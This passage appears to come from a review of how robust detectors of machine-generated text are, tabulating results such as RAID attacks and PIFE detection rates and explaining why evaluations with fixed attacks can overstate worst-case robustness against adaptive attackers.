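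| Jones and colleagues, robust encodings | Make any permitted typo, all checked | 71.3% accuracy |
| Shill and Nandi, cleaning rules | Apply fixed attacks | Full recovery from invisible characters, none from synonyms |
| *DeBERTa-ConPara*, raw training and cleaned input | Apply RAID's fixed attacks | 96.57% TPR at 1% FPR |
| Teja and colleagues, PIFE | Apply fixed attacks | 82.6% to 99.9% TPR at 1% FPR |

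Only the test of robust encodings measures the worst case exactly, and it covers only one kind of change, a single typo per word. In the last three tests, the attacker can't adapt to the defence. This matters little for character changes that the rules reverse exactly, but it matters a great deal for changes in wording and for distance features.

PIFE's lowest detection rate against any of the 21 attacks is 82.6%, but the rate could be lower against an attacker who picks the best attack for each text. If the same articles escaped detection every time, it would still be 82.6%. But the percentages of missed texts add up to 157 across the attacks, so if different articles escaped each time, the rate could be as low as zero. Teja and colleagues could narrow this range without running a new attack by counting the articles that PIFE caught in all 21 versions.
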